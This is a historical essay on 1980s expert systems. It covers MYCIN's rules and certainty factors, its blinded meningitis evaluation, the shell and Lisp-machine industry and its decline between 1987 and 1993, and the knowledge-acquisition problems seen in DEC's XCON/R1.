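# The collapse of expert systems in the late 1980s, and why the method did not return

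## What was an expert system, and what was it expected to lead to?

An expert system is a computer program that solves problems in a narrow field by applying rules taken from human specialists. Researchers at Stanford University built some of the first ones in the 1960s and 1970s, for chemistry and then for medicine. In the early 1980s, expert systems became the main commercial form of artificial intelligence (AI). Companies used them for many tasks, including configuring computers and looking for mineral deposits. Many researchers also saw them as an early step toward more general machine intelligence. The expert systems industry collapsed between 1987 and 1993, and AI later recovered with methods that learn from data.

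One of the best documented of these programs is MYCIN, which physicians and computer scientists at Stanford began in 1972. It advised doctors on which drugs to give for bacterial infections of the blood and, later, for meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. The group's account, *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, divides an expert system into two main parts. The knowledge base holds the facts and rules of the field. The inference engine is a general program that applies those rules to a particular case.

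*Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) used a payroll program to explain why an expert system keeps its knowledge separate from the engine that applies it. A payroll program contains a good deal of knowledge about tax, but in a form that only produces pay slips. An employee can't use it to find out how two more deductions would change their tax bill, and a programmer would have to recode the same tax rules to make that possible. If the rules were in a separate knowledge base, one engine could use them for both tasks.

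MYCIN's knowledge base consisted mostly of production rules, which are if-then statements. It had 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. Few of the rules were certain, and the specialists who supplied them used phrases such as "suggests" or "lends credence to". MYCIN's developers therefore attached a certainty factor to each conclusion, a number between −1 (definitely false) and +1 (definitely true).

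### A small case

Suppose a bacterium has grown in a patient's blood culture and the goal is to identify it. Two rules bear on whether it is *Bacteroides*, a genus that lives in the gut. The first is MYCIN's Rule 36, which van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* gives in full. Under this rule, if the organism is negative on the Gram stain (a laboratory dye test), rod-shaped and anaerobic (it grows without oxygen), there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is *Bacteroides*. The second is an invented rule with simple numbers. If the organism entered the blood from the gut, there is suggestive evidence (0.5) for the same conclusion.

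1. The engine retrieves the rules whose conclusions concern an organism's identity, and starts with Rule 36.
2. The first condition needs a Gram stain result, and the record of the case has none. A stain is a plain laboratory finding, so the program prints a question and the doctor types "negative". Shape and oxygen follow in the same way.
3. All three conditions hold with certainty, so *Bacteroides* receives 0.6.
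4. The second rule needs the route of entry. That calls for judgement, so the engine makes it a new goal and searches for rules that would settle it. Only when it finds none does it print a question. The doctor answers "gut", and the rule contributes 0.5.
5. The engine combines the two factors, a and b, by the formula a + b(1 − a). Here that is 0.6 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8.

With this formula, each new piece of support closes part of the remaining distance to certainty. After the first rule that distance is 0.4, and the second rule closes half of it. The order of the rules makes no difference, since 0.5 + 0.6 × (1 − 0.5) is also 0.8. Doubt in the data lowers the result. If the doctor had been only 0.8 sure that the organism was anaerobic, the engine would have multiplied Rule 36's 0.6 by 0.8, the lowest value among the rule's three conditions. The rule would then have contributed 0.48, bringing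 the total to 0.74.

Working from the goal back to the data in this way is called backward chaining, and in a real consultation the chain is longer. Shortliffe traces one in *Details of the Consultation System*. Under the first rule, the program chooses drugs if some organism requires treatment. Whether an organism requires treatment depends on whether it is causing significant disease, and one sign of that is that the culture came from a normally sterile part of the body. No rule can infer where the culture came from, so that becomes a question for the doctor. A consultation of about fifty questions develops this way from a single starting rule.

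The program asked each question to test a rule, so it could also explain why it was asking. A doctor who typed WHY instead of answering saw the rule that the engine was trying to apply. Typing WHY again showed the goal above that rule, and each further WHY went one level higher. HOW worked in the other direction, listing the rules behind a conclusion the program had already reached.

In forward chaining, the engine starts with all the available facts (negative stain, rod shape, no oxygen, entry from the gut), applies every rule whose conditions they satisfy, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats until no rule adds anything new. In the small case it would reach the same 0.8. Backward chaining suits a consultation, where information is hard to get and most possible questions are irrelevant to the patient, while forward chaining suits a task in which the data arrive complete, such as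 a customer's order for a computer. XCON, the program that configured such orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation, used forward chaining.

MYCIN at first totalled the evidence for and against a hypothesis separately and subtracted one total from the other. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another chapter of the group's history, eight or nine favourable rules could bring a hypothesis to 0.999, and a single contrary rule of 0.8 would then reduce it to 0.199, just under the 0.2 threshold for counting a hypothesis as supported. In about 1977 the group changed the formula for conflicting evidence, and the same case came out at 0.99. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985) showed that a deeper fault remained, because the original definition of certainty factors was inconsistent with the functions that combined them. Builders of other rule-based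 systems adopted certainty factors anyway, and according to *The Certainty-Factor Model*, an encyclopedia article, they became the standard treatment of uncertainty in such systems.

### MYCIN against the specialists

An early test of MYCIN on blood infections had gone well, but the judges knew which advice came from the computer, and they disagreed among themselves about the right treatment. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, first published in 1979, Yu, Fagan and colleagues kept the judges from knowing which advice was MYCIN's. A physician with no knowledge of MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult meningitis cases from the records of a county hospital, including at least one each of bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous meningitis. Five Stanford faculty specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written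 summaries that supplied MYCIN's input. MYCIN's prescriptions and the treatment the patients had actually received brought the total to ten sets.

Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all one hundred prescriptions, in random order and a uniform format, without knowing that a computer had written some of them. A prescription counted as acceptable if the specialist thought it equivalent to their own choice or a reasonable alternative.

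| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (of 80) | Cases acceptable to a majority (of 10) | Cases where a treatable pathogen went uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Best-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

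The five faculty members averaged 55.5%. MYCIN therefore came first, but it led the best of them by only two ratings out of eighty, and there were only ten cases. The statistical test that Yu and colleagues report shows that the ten prescribers were not all equally good, but it does not by itself establish that MYCIN was better than the best specialist. The study does support the claim that MYCIN performed at about the specialists' level on cases chosen to be hard. MYCIN also prescribed drugs sparingly. The county hospital's doctors had covered every treatable pathogen too, but largely by giving several broad-spectrum drugs at once. In six of the ten cases, they gave two or three drugs where one or none would have been enough.

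No prescriber satisfied the evaluators much more than two-thirds of the time, because the evaluators disagreed with each other. In the three cases where MYCIN failed to win a majority, it had prescribed penicillin alone, and many or most of the evaluators wanted a combination. In one of these, a case of meningococcal meningitis, four evaluators favored penicillin alone and four favored penicillin with a second drug.

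MYCIN never entered routine clinical use. Yu and colleagues had left open whether doctors would accept it, what it would cost, what legal issues it would raise and whether it would improve patients' outcomes. The National Academies, discussing expert systems for the space station, later called it a classic, "although not actively used". One reason, according to Senator (2026) in *Implications for AI Research*, is that diagnosis is a small part of a doctor's work, so any medical expert system that solves it saves the doctor little. The ratings were for prescriptions MYCIN made from summaries that people had already compiled, so although they tested its rules well, they were poor evidence of how useful it would be on a ward.

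### Emptying the program

MYCIN's engine contained nothing about bacteria, so the Stanford group could remove the medical rules and keep the rest as EMYCIN. *The Emycin Manual* (Van Melle, Scott and colleagues) describes it as a tool for building consultation programs in any field where production rules and backward chaining would work. EMYCIN kept MYCIN's certainty factors and its ability to explain its reasoning. Adding about 250 rules on the lungs to EMYCIN produced PUFF, a program that interpreted the results of breathing tests.

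EMYCIN was the model for what software companies in the 1980s called a shell, an inference engine sold without a knowledge base so that customers could add their own rules. Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* describes how a knowledge engineer wrote those rules. The engineer interviewed a specialist, drafted rules from the answers, loaded them into the engine and ran test cases. When the program went wrong, the engineer traced the chain of rules back to the error and asked the specialist what should change. At Stanford, the physicians found chained rules easier to follow and criticise than the networks of linked concepts that the group had considered first. It also helped that Shortliffe could quickly show them what the rules from each meeting did. Even so, getting knowledge out of specialists was slow, a difficulty later called the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck.

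Many of these programs ran on Lisp machines, workstations with processors designed for Lisp, the main programming language of AI research at the time. These machines ran large Lisp programs quickly and let a single programmer write, test and change a system while it was running.

### Why more knowledge looked like a route

Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, started the chemistry program DENDRAL with the geneticist Joshua Lederberg in the mid-1960s. From this work he concluded that a program's competence depends much more on the knowledge it contains about its subject than on its inference procedure, a view summed up in the slogan "in the knowledge lies the power". Earlier AI research had mostly looked for powerful general methods of reasoning, but these struggled with realistic problems because there were too many possibilities to search. DENDRAL did well at working out the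 structure of molecules because it contained a great deal of chemistry. Feigenbaum later claimed, according to Communications of the ACM, that a few hundred well-chosen rules were enough to match the decisions of a skilled professional.

MYCIN gave the thesis real support. Its engine was simple, and Yu and colleagues attributed the program's good performance mainly to a knowledge base that covered meningitis more fully than most physicians could. In a second experiment, in 1979, William Clancey and Greg Cooper reran the ten meningitis cases after rounding the certainty factors in the rules from a scale of a thousand steps to much coarser ones. With five steps, the recommended therapy did not change in any case. With three, it changed in one case, and with two, so that every positive factor became 0, 0.5 or 1, it changed in three. The precision of the numbers hardly mattered as long as the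 rules were there. Some of this stability came from medicine itself, however, since one drug often covers several organisms and a wrong guess about the organism can still lead to the right prescription.

If one engine could work for both infections and lung disease, then a program's competence in a field depended on its knowledge base, and people knew how to enlarge a knowledge base. Each rule was meant to be self-contained, so van Melle could describe adding or deleting one without drastically affecting the whole. MYCIN itself had grown this way, from blood infections into meningitis. Researchers could continue without a new theory of intelligence. They could add more fields, and then the everyday knowledge that specialists take for granted, until a program knew enough to reason across subjects and learn the rest by reading. This was the plan behind Cyc, the largest attempt of the kind.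 Progress was expected to be a matter of effort and money. Bobrow and colleagues called the most ambitious form of this work the "high road", meaning systems with knowledge of first principles and common sense, general enough to span domains.

They also pointed out how far MYCIN was from it. Its rules linked symptoms to diseases and diseases to drugs, with no model of how a disease produces its symptoms or how a treatment works. High-road systems existed in 1986, but only for research, because they were too slow for practical problems of any size. MYCIN and PUFF shared an engine, which was the less important part according to Feigenbaum's own thesis. The rules about meningitis were no help in interpreting breathing tests. The two programs were good evidence that knowledge produces competence in one field after another, but the knowledge had to be built separately for each. Neither program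 tested the hope that knowledge from one field would eventually help in another.

Members of the MYCIN group also doubted that rules simply add up, even within a single field. In February 1976 they argued by email about the meningitis rules, many of which carried factors of 0.05 or 0.1, too weak to matter until several applied together. Victor Yu, the physician developing the rules, held that they captured how clinicians gather small clues, and that the alternative was a far larger set of rules covering every combination. Clancey objected that a rule that means nothing on its own is not an independent piece of knowledge, and that some combinations of these clues would make no medical sense. Jan Aikins, another member, worried about whether a doctor in Boston could add a meningitis rule without hurting the performance of the existing rules.

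## What collapsed between 1987 and 1993, and what did not?

Despite the doubts inside the MYCIN group, a business grew up around programs like theirs. By 1986, companies were buying Lisp machines to write expert systems on and shells to write them with, and the American, Japanese and British governments were paying for large research programmes. The money ran out at different times, though histories often treat the end as a single event, the start of an AI winter (a period when funding for AI and interest in it fall sharply). The market for Lisp machines began to collapse in 1987. The best-known sellers of shells lost money in 1987 and 1988, yet total sales of shells were still rising in 1989. The government programmes wound down between 1987 and 1992.

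### Lisp machines

Researchers at MIT built the first Lisp machines in the 1970s, and in 1980 members of the group started two rival companies to sell them, Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI) and Symbolics. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999) traces both companies through press reports and industry interviews. LMI built its early machines by hand and sold about a dozen in its first year, at $100,000 each. Texas Instruments and Xerox later entered the market, which was worth $85 million in 1985 and about $200 million in 1986. Symbolics had 58% of the 1986 market, LMI 13%, Texas Instruments 12% and Xerox 9%.

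LMI failed first, filing for bankruptcy on April 1, 1987. It had raised $40 million from investors without making a profit since 1980. Xerox moved its Lisp business into a new company, Envos, in 1988 and shut it down a year later. Texas Instruments stopped selling its machine, the Explorer, early in 1991.

Symbolics lasted longest. It built between 1,000 and 2,000 of its main model, the 3600, and sold shares to the public in November 1984. The price of a Symbolics machine then fell from $140,000 to $40,000 in six years. By 1987, Phillips writes, "everyone who wanted a Lisp machine had one". General-purpose workstations from Sun Microsystems could also run Lisp, at about half the price. Tom Knight, who designed the MIT machine before joining Symbolics, thought his company's product was still much better to program on. Symbolics had also signed ten-year leases on offices in 1986, expecting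 growth that did not happen. It cut its staff to 450, put its processor on boards that fitted inside Macintoshes and Sun workstations, and returned to profit for a time. It filed for bankruptcy on January 28, 1993. By 1999, an ordinary workstation from the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) could imitate a Symbolics machine in software, running about as fast as Symbolics' fastest chips.

People who wanted to build expert systems could therefore do without the special hardware. The best contemporary estimates come from Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990), an annual survey in a trade newsletter edited by Paul Harmon. In January 1990 Harmon estimated that Lisp workstations made up 20% of the hardware in use for expert systems, and believed that customers had bought most of them before 1989. PCs, Unix workstations, DEC machines and IBM mainframes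 made up most of the rest. PICON, an LMI expert system for controlling industrial processes, outlived the company. The group that had developed it left in the summer of 1986 to found Gensym, which went public ten years later and had annual revenue of $35 million by 1999.

### The Gang of Four

In August 1986, the Los Angeles Times' *Software Gang Puts 'Experts' in the Office* profiled four software companies known in the industry as the "Gang of Four": Teknowledge, IntelliCorp, Inference and Carnegie Group. The president of Inference promised "the dawn of the second generation of the computing industry". Two years later all four had lost money and cut staff, according to *Expert Systems—The Second Wave* (Johnson, Hewett and colleagues, 1988), a report by the London market analysts Ovum. Most of the British companies that had pioneered expert systems were losing money too.

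Teknowledge had twenty founders, including Edward Feigenbaum, and based its main shell, S.1, on EMYCIN. When it went public in March 1986, its shares sold for 81 times annual earnings. At a 2018 reunion of the industry's pioneers, recorded by the Computer History Museum, Feigenbaum accused the early companies of hubris. He said they had believed their software was hard to duplicate until a $99 PC program did the same job as a shell priced at about $20,000. In 1988 Teknowledge lost $10 million on revenue of $14 million. It then merged with American Cimflex, a maker of computer systems for factories, which took majority ownership. The company went back to its old name in 1993, made a profit by the end of 1994, and relied mainly on contracts from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Senator says it stopped operating between 2007 and 2010, while Denny Brown, an early employee, dated its bankruptcy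 to December 2013 in the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018), the transcript of another session of the reunion. Both could be right, since a company can stop work years before its bankruptcy.

IntelliCorp recovered from its losses for a while. Its shell, KEE, had gone on sale at the end of 1983 and cost about $60,000. In 1989 the company earned almost $1 million on revenue of $22 million, but according to Phillips, that was its last profitable year. In 1990 it bought another company's programming tool, Kappa, and began to play down KEE. Confused customers stopped buying. A $34 million sale of the company, agreed in August 1991, fell through in November when the buyer announced an unexpected loss. IntelliCorp turned to software for managing business operations and sold its assets in 2019.

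Inference survived from 1988 to 1990 on consulting, which brought in all of its profit. It had also adapted its shell, ART, to run on PCs, DEC machines and IBM mainframes. Its consultants then developed a program that answered questions in customer-service call centres by finding similar past cases. In 1995 the part of the company with that program went public under the Inference name, and a new company, Brightware, took over ART. Another firm acquired Inference in 1999.

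Four professors at Carnegie Mellon University started Carnegie Group, and DEC, Ford, Boeing, Texas Instruments and the telephone company US West bought stakes in it. Much of its work was custom software for these companies, and custom work still made up 70% of revenue in 1990. Mark Fox, one of the founders, told the Computer History Museum that the company became profitable after he replaced its chief executive in the mid-1980s. But according to a Harvard Business School case cited by Phillips and written much nearer the time, the company had never posted a profit by 1989. By 1992 it had recorded eight profitable quarters. It went public in 1995, and the British firm Logica bought it in 1998. Fox remembered a price of about $15 million, but Logica's announcement, which is better evidence, gave $35 million.

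None of the four closed between 1987 and 1993. One after another, they gave up selling an expensive general-purpose shell as their main business and moved into consulting or other software. Smaller companies did close, including Palladian, which sold expert systems for financial and factory planning and shut in May 1989 after spending more than $20 million of venture capital. Others sold themselves at low prices. Advanced Decision Systems, which built custom systems mainly for the government, sold for about $10 million in 1991. Its co-founder Brian McCune thought it would have been worth twice as much two years earlier.

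Some newer rivals did well during the supposed collapse. AICorp, which sold a shell for IBM mainframes, went public in June 1990, valued at $80 million. Its main competitor was Aion. According to Software Memories' *AI memories*, a former industry analyst's recollections, Aion outlasted the Gang of Four, perhaps because it had aimed at large companies' mainframes. The two companies merged as Trinzic in 1992, and the data-warehousing company Platinum Technology absorbed Trinzic in 1995.

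### Sales of shells

Harmon's newsletter estimated how much American vendors earned from shells and similar software for building expert systems. The figures below are in millions of dollars and exclude consulting.

| Type of tool | 1988 | 1989 | 1990 (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small tools for PCs and Macintoshes | 11 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Mid-size tools for PCs and workstations | 22.5 | 23.5 | 30 |
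| Mainframe tools | 11 | 22 | 40 |
| Tools written in Lisp | 20 | 22.5 | 20 |
| Tools for one kind of problem | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Total | 67.5 | 80.5 | 108.5 |

Harmon warned readers not to trust any single number. He had asked vendors and customers for figures, added notes from past conversations and other people's estimates, and "massaged" the numbers until they were more or less consistent. Many vendors had been reluctant to answer that year. He was confident only of the overall picture. The earlier estimates he had been able to check had usually been a little high, but Ovum's figures were about twice his.

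The table also conflicts with the article's text on sales of mid-size tools. The text gives $23.5 million for 1988 and about $30 million for 1989, but the table lists the same amounts under 1989 and 1990. The text is probably correct, because its figures of 3,500 copies sold in 1988 and 4,500 in 1989 work out at about $6,700 a copy in both years. With the text's figures, total sales become $68.5 million in 1988 and $87 million in 1989, and sales growth in 1989 is 27% rather than 19%.

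Most of the growth in the table came from mainframe tools, whose revenue doubled. Companies that chose a mainframe shell usually bought one or a few copies of it, then many copies of its PC version for their programmers to learn and develop on. As a result, Aion sold more mid-size tools in 1989 than any other vendor. Revenue from small, cheap tools fell by about 40%, although the leading one, VP-Expert, had sold some 60,000 copies, a large portion of them to schools.

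Revenue from Lisp tools still rose slightly in 1989, although part of the increase may have come from two more products that Harmon had moved into that category. Vendors had already begun to abandon Lisp in their own programming. Teknowledge announced at the end of 1985 that it would drop Lisp for C, a general-purpose language that ran on almost any computer, and most of its competitors followed.

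Shells were a small business, however. All the tools sold in the United States in 1989 brought in less than half of what Lisp machines had in 1986. An extra $13 million a year or so from software could not make up for the loss of a $200 million hardware market, so the specialist industry could shrink while sales of its software grew. Some of the hardware money went to larger companies. Sun attributed about 5% of its revenue to AI, and IBM and DEC saw expert systems as a way to sell more computers.

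Customers were also putting more expert systems into use during the vendors' worst years. Johnson and colleagues contacted 29 banks in the United States and Europe in the second quarter of 1988 and found expert systems in operation at 19 of them. Of the 12 banks they studied more closely, at least seven had put their systems into operation within the previous year. Ovum had picked banks that were known to be ahead, so the survey doesn't measure how common expert systems were in banking, but it does show new ones entering service in 1987 and 1988. By the start of 1990, Harmon counted several hundred medium-sized to large systems in use at American companies, and several thousand smaller ones. Both Ovum and Harmon sold their research to people interested in expert systems, so they had some reason to be hopeful. But they also reported the vendors' losses plainly, which makes their evidence of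 growing use easier to believe.

### Government programmes

Japan's Fifth Generation project began in the early 1980s as a joint effort of government, industry and universities. It was meant to produce, by 1992, a new kind of computer that could reason with stored knowledge and communicate in ordinary language. The government spent about ¥54 billion (roughly $400 million) on it. The project ended in 1992 without reaching all of its goals, and fears that Japan would dominate AI proved unfounded.

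Those fears had led the United States and Britain to fund computing research. Feigenbaum campaigned for a national programme in the United States, warning that Japan would overtake American computing as it had overtaken American television manufacturing. In 1983 DARPA launched the Strategic Computing Initiative, and Britain started the Alvey programme. Alvey had a budget of about £350 million over five years, £200 million of it from the government and the rest from industry. It covered knowledge-based systems, speech technology, software engineering and chip design, so expert systems received only part of the money. It ended on schedule in 1988.

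Strategic Computing was the programme most closely tied to the American vendors. Phillips puts it at $700 million and describes it as money for aerospace companies to become expert in AI. The historian Thomas Haigh, writing in Communications of the ACM, describes a broader programme that also paid for microelectronics and highly parallel supercomputers. DARPA had promised Congress direct military uses. The plan assumed that expert systems, language understanding and computer vision already worked well enough for large-scale use and needed only faster hardware. A self-driving military vehicle was one of the test cases.

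Speech recognition made good progress, but other projects disappointed, and the Reagan administration's budget cuts reduced the programme further. DARPA abandoned the vehicle at the end of 1987, though related work it had funded at Carnegie Mellon became a foundation for later self-driving cars. The agency's leaders moved its computing research toward high-performance numerical calculation and let Strategic Computing fade away without ever formally declaring it a failure.

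Of the three programmes, only the American one lost its funding partway through because of disappointing results, while the other two reached the end of a fixed term. The American cuts also hurt the vendors most directly. Phillips argues that government spending had created an artificial market for expert system tools, and reports that many AI companies got into trouble when official interest fell in early 1987. Some government money continued, including DARPA's later contracts with Teknowledge, and Carnegie Group kept its defence business, 40% of its revenue, until 1992.

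### Titles and phrases

Senator measured the longer decline by counting paper titles at two conferences of the main American AI association. At the research conference, AAAI, eight titles contained the word "expert" in 1980 and nine in 1982. The organisers put 19 papers in an expert systems category in 1983 but only six in 1984, though the drop may reflect how they sorted papers as much as a loss of interest. Between 1989 and 1996, expert systems disappeared from the titles.

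The second conference, Innovative Applications of AI (IAAI), began in 1989 and at first accepted only systems already in use.

| Year | IAAI papers | Titles with "expert" | Titles with "knowledge" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 30 | 6 | 6 |
| 1990 | 22 | 7 | 3 |
| 1991 | 21 | 8 | 4 |
| 1992 | 19 | 1 | 7 |
| 1993 | 16 | 5 | 6 |
| 1994 | 16 | 5 | 0 |
| 1995 | 17 | 1 | 3 |
| 1996 | 18 | 4 | 1 |

The numbers are small and vary widely from year to year. The share of "expert" titles hardly fell between 1989–1992 and 1993–1996, from 24% (22 of 92 papers) to 22% (15 of 67). The share of "knowledge" titles fell more, from 22% to 15%. Researchers had stopped presenting expert systems as a subject of research several years before companies stopped presenting them as working applications.

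The phrase "expert systems" rose and fell steeply in books. Haigh measured this with Google's Ngram Viewer, which tracks how often phrases appear in a large collection of English texts. At its peak in the late 1980s, "expert systems" was as common as "artificial intelligence". Both phrases became much rarer in the 1990s, and "expert systems" fell faster. By 2010, "artificial intelligence" appeared less than a third as often as at its peak.

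These counts also reflect changes in terminology. By 1988 some vendors were already avoiding the words "AI" and "expert systems" because overselling had put customers off, and Harmon expected people to say "knowledge-based systems" instead. A company could keep using its rules under another name without this showing up in the book counts or conference titles.

Haigh also cautions that the usual history of AI is almost entirely American and British. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s. Johnson and colleagues also found less dramatic change in continental Europe, where the business was at an earlier stage and large electronics companies such as Siemens, Bull and Olivetti did much of the development themselves.

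## Why was expert knowledge so hard to put into a machine and keep current?

A company that bought a shell in the 1980s still had to supply the rules. In 1980, Edward Feigenbaum had called this work, known as knowledge acquisition, the critical bottleneck of artificial intelligence. His group at Stanford had already met this problem with DENDRAL. In the earliest version, the atomic weight of carbon was part of a Lisp function, and programmers had to change the function whenever they needed a new element or isotope. Separate rules were easier to edit than functions, but someone still had to find out from specialists what the rules should be and keep them up to date.

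The best-documented case is XCON, the program that configured computers for DEC. John McDermott, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, began work on it in December 1978 and published it under the name R1. It became one of the industry's main successes. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon*, a lecture page, gives figures of 80,000 orders by 1986, 95–98% accuracy, and an estimated saving to DEC of $25 million a year. McDermott also published unusually frank counts of the program's rules and mistakes, which show how hard knowledge acquisition was even when it went well.

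### Interviews, test orders and corrections

DEC let customers choose their components one by one, so most of the computers it sold were one of a kind. An order for a VAX-11/780, the model McDermott started with, typically involved about 90 components. Someone had to check that none was missing and decide where each one went. DEC had tried several times to write a conventional program for this and failed. DEC supported 420 components, each with about eight relevant properties, such as voltage or number of ports. These facts were simple, but compiling them took about three person-months because the company had no single source for them. The rules for combining components were harder to collect, since many of them were unwritten.

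*R1* (McDermott, 1980) describes how McDermott collected the specialists' knowledge. He spent five or six days learning the basics at DEC and read two manuals several times. The specialists could easily describe the main subtasks and their order. Within a subtask, their descriptions usually took the form "do y, unless z", so McDermott asked which actions suited the subtask and then pressed for the exceptions to each action.

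He wrote one rule for the ordinary case and further rules for the exceptions. For example, R1's ordinary rule for power supplies installs one when a module is in its cabinet, a supply is available and there is room for it. A unibus adaptor, which connects the computer to devices such as disk drives, also needs a particular regulator. A separate rule therefore repeats the ordinary conditions, adds that the module is a unibus adaptor and that the regulator is available, and installs both parts. When both rules apply, the engine chooses the one that matches more facts, on the assumption that it fits the situation more closely.

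The prototype of April 1979 had about 250 rules and had taken about three person-months. It configured simple orders correctly but made many mistakes on complex ones. McDermott showed its diagrams to specialists, who pointed out mistakes. The faulty rule was usually easy to find, because a subtask had only about eight rules on average. For each mistake, he asked the specialist what they would have done instead and how they would have known to do it. Sometimes the answer depended on a fact R1 already had, and McDermott could copy the rule and add a condition to the copy. More often it depended on something R1 had never looked up, so he also had to write rules to retrieve it. He called this "rule splitting". Talking about one mistake usually brought up related knowledge too, as McDermott recalled in *The Formative Years* (1981), and he could write several new rules after each conversation.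 By the end of September 1979, R1 had about 750 rules.

### What the specialists left out

McDermott had assumed that his early interviews covered most of what mattered. When R1 began to process real orders, the specialists would look at a diagram, then look at him strangely and ask how the program could have done that. The conditions they had left out usually seemed obvious once someone explained them. He had pressed for anything missing, and the specialists had typically assured him there was nothing more to tell. For two subtasks he took them at their word and wrote the knowledge as fixed Lisp routines. The specialists turned out to be wrong, and rules later replaced the routines.

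McDermott suspected that specialists recall a condition when they see a situation where it applies, but not when someone merely names an action. He did not test this, and he acknowledged that he might just have been bad at pressing people for answers. Other builders had similar trouble. *First generation expert systems* (1988), a review of interviewing methods, found that these methods often relied too much on textbooks and on specialists' own accounts of how they solved problems. By then researchers were also working on tools that specialists could use without an interviewer, and on programs that derived rules from past examples.

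Specialists also disagree with each other, so a knowledge engineer has to choose whose answer goes into the rule. The MYCIN evaluators who split four to four over penicillin would have given two different rules for that case. Configuring computers left less room for opinion, since a computer with the wrong cable does not work, but people at DEC still disagreed about what R1 should do. About a fifth of orders arrived incomplete, and one of R1's main purposes was to add the missing components. In July 1980 a manager at an assembly plant complained that a diagram of the completed system was no use to the plants, because they put together whatever an incomplete order allowed while they asked the customer about the rest. McDermott and two colleagues at DEC changed the program to configure each incomplete order a second time, leaving out the components that could not work without the missing ones.

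At the telephone company AT&T, even the written sources conflicted. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993), in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, explain that the official record of each product was a set of engineering drawings, which not everyone could read. Staff copied the information into paper guides, spreadsheets and small programs, which often went out of date. Two employees faithfully following different documents could therefore give different answers about the same product.

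### Could specialists state their knowledge at all?

Some critics thought that even skilled interviewing would miss much of what experts know. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that beginners follow rules, while experts recognise from long experience what a situation calls for. If he is right, the rules an expert recites to a knowledge engineer are largely a beginner's rules, and a program that follows them may become competent but not expert. The sociologist Harry Collins studied physicists who were trying to build a new kind of laser in the early 1970s. He found that nobody succeeded from written instructions alone, and that those who succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser. The anthropologist Diana Forsythe, who spent years observing knowledge engineers, reported that they treated knowledge as something in one person's head that an interview could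 extract, and paid little attention to what specialists did on the job.

Knowledge engineers could answer that a program does not have to solve a problem the way a person does. DEC's human configurers, especially the novices, often made a decision, found that it did not work and went back to change it. R1, for example, almost never had to go back, because its rules made the decisions in a suitable order. Six specialists who checked its work in late 1979 thought it likely to do better than the people who normally did the job, who had lapses of attention. R1's development also suggests that unstated knowledge can sometimes be put into words. Specialists who could not list the conditions in advance could still see that a diagram was wrong and explain why, and McDermott could turn the explanation into a rule.

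This is strong evidence against Dreyfus for one kind of work. The parts of a computer have listed properties, and people can check whether a configuration is right. The evidence doesn't carry over easily to skills like those of Collins's laser builders, who could follow the instructions and still not get a working laser. R1 also gives some support to Forsythe's complaint about method, because the interviews alone produced a program that only worked on simple orders. Even where specialists could state every exception, they tended to do so after seeing a mistake, and the knowledge engineer had to supply the mistakes. How long that took depended on how many exceptions there were. (The builders of Cyc later took on the much larger job of writing down common sense.)

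### Exceptions and rule counts

In the spring of 1979, McDermott guessed that the R1 prototype had about half the knowledge it needed. It actually had about a third, and R1 turned out to need twice as much knowledge for special situations as for the basic task.

One of those special situations concerns backplanes, the frames that circuit boards plug into. A nine-slot backplane can usually replace two four-slot ones, but not the second and third in a box. All the boards in a backplane must draw power from the same regulator, and one regulator supplies the first two four-slot positions while another supplies the rest.

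McDermott also counted how often R1 used each rule in configuring 20 sample orders. He left out the rules that printed the results. About a third of the remaining rules applied to every order, about a third applied to none, and the others were spread fairly evenly in between. McDermott expected that 200 orders would leave very few rules unused. If so, a knowledge engineer who had worked through 20 orders could still have missed a large part of what the program needed.

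The early papers seem to disagree about the number of rules. The technical report of April 1980 says that McDermott extracted 480 rules from the specialists, but it also says that R1 had 772. A condensed conference version, also titled *R1* (McDermott, 1980), explains the difference in a footnote. Only 480 of the 772 rules were about configuring computers. According to the longer report, the other 292 did general work:

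- 106 rules produced the output.
- 84 rules ended a subtask when there was nothing left to do in it.
- 54 rules counted things.
- 48 rules set up empty data structures for other rules to fill.

McDermott admitted with some embarrassment that one general rule could replace all 84 rules for ending subtasks. The prototype's reported size also depends on which rules are counted. It had about 250 rules in total, but the 1980 papers count only configuration rules and give "fewer than 200".

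In 1980 McDermott and three colleagues rewrote R1 in OPS5, a newer version of its programming language. They expected this to make the program easier to maintain, since a year of additions had left it repetitive and hard to follow. The new version had about 500 rules and could do more than the old one. The group eliminated about 150 of the old rules by removing repetition, finding more general rules and simplifying the method. The number of rules is therefore only a rough measure of knowledge, and the "twice as much" figure for special situations is also rough. The program soon began to grow again.

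| Date | Rules | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | about 250 | Prototype for simple orders |
| September 1979 | about 750 | Special situations added |
| June 1980 | about 500 | Rewritten in OPS5 |
| December 1980 | about 850 | New abilities and corrections |
| 1984 | 2,500 | All VAX-11 models made in the United States |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Last count before DEC replaced the rule language |

### Brittleness

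Brittleness is a system's tendency to fail abruptly on cases just outside what its rules cover. One cause, according to Bobrow and colleagues, is that the rules of systems like MYCIN often don't specify the limits of what they cover. A specialist can usually recognize an unfamiliar case, but a program will apply its rules as usual if they happen to match it.

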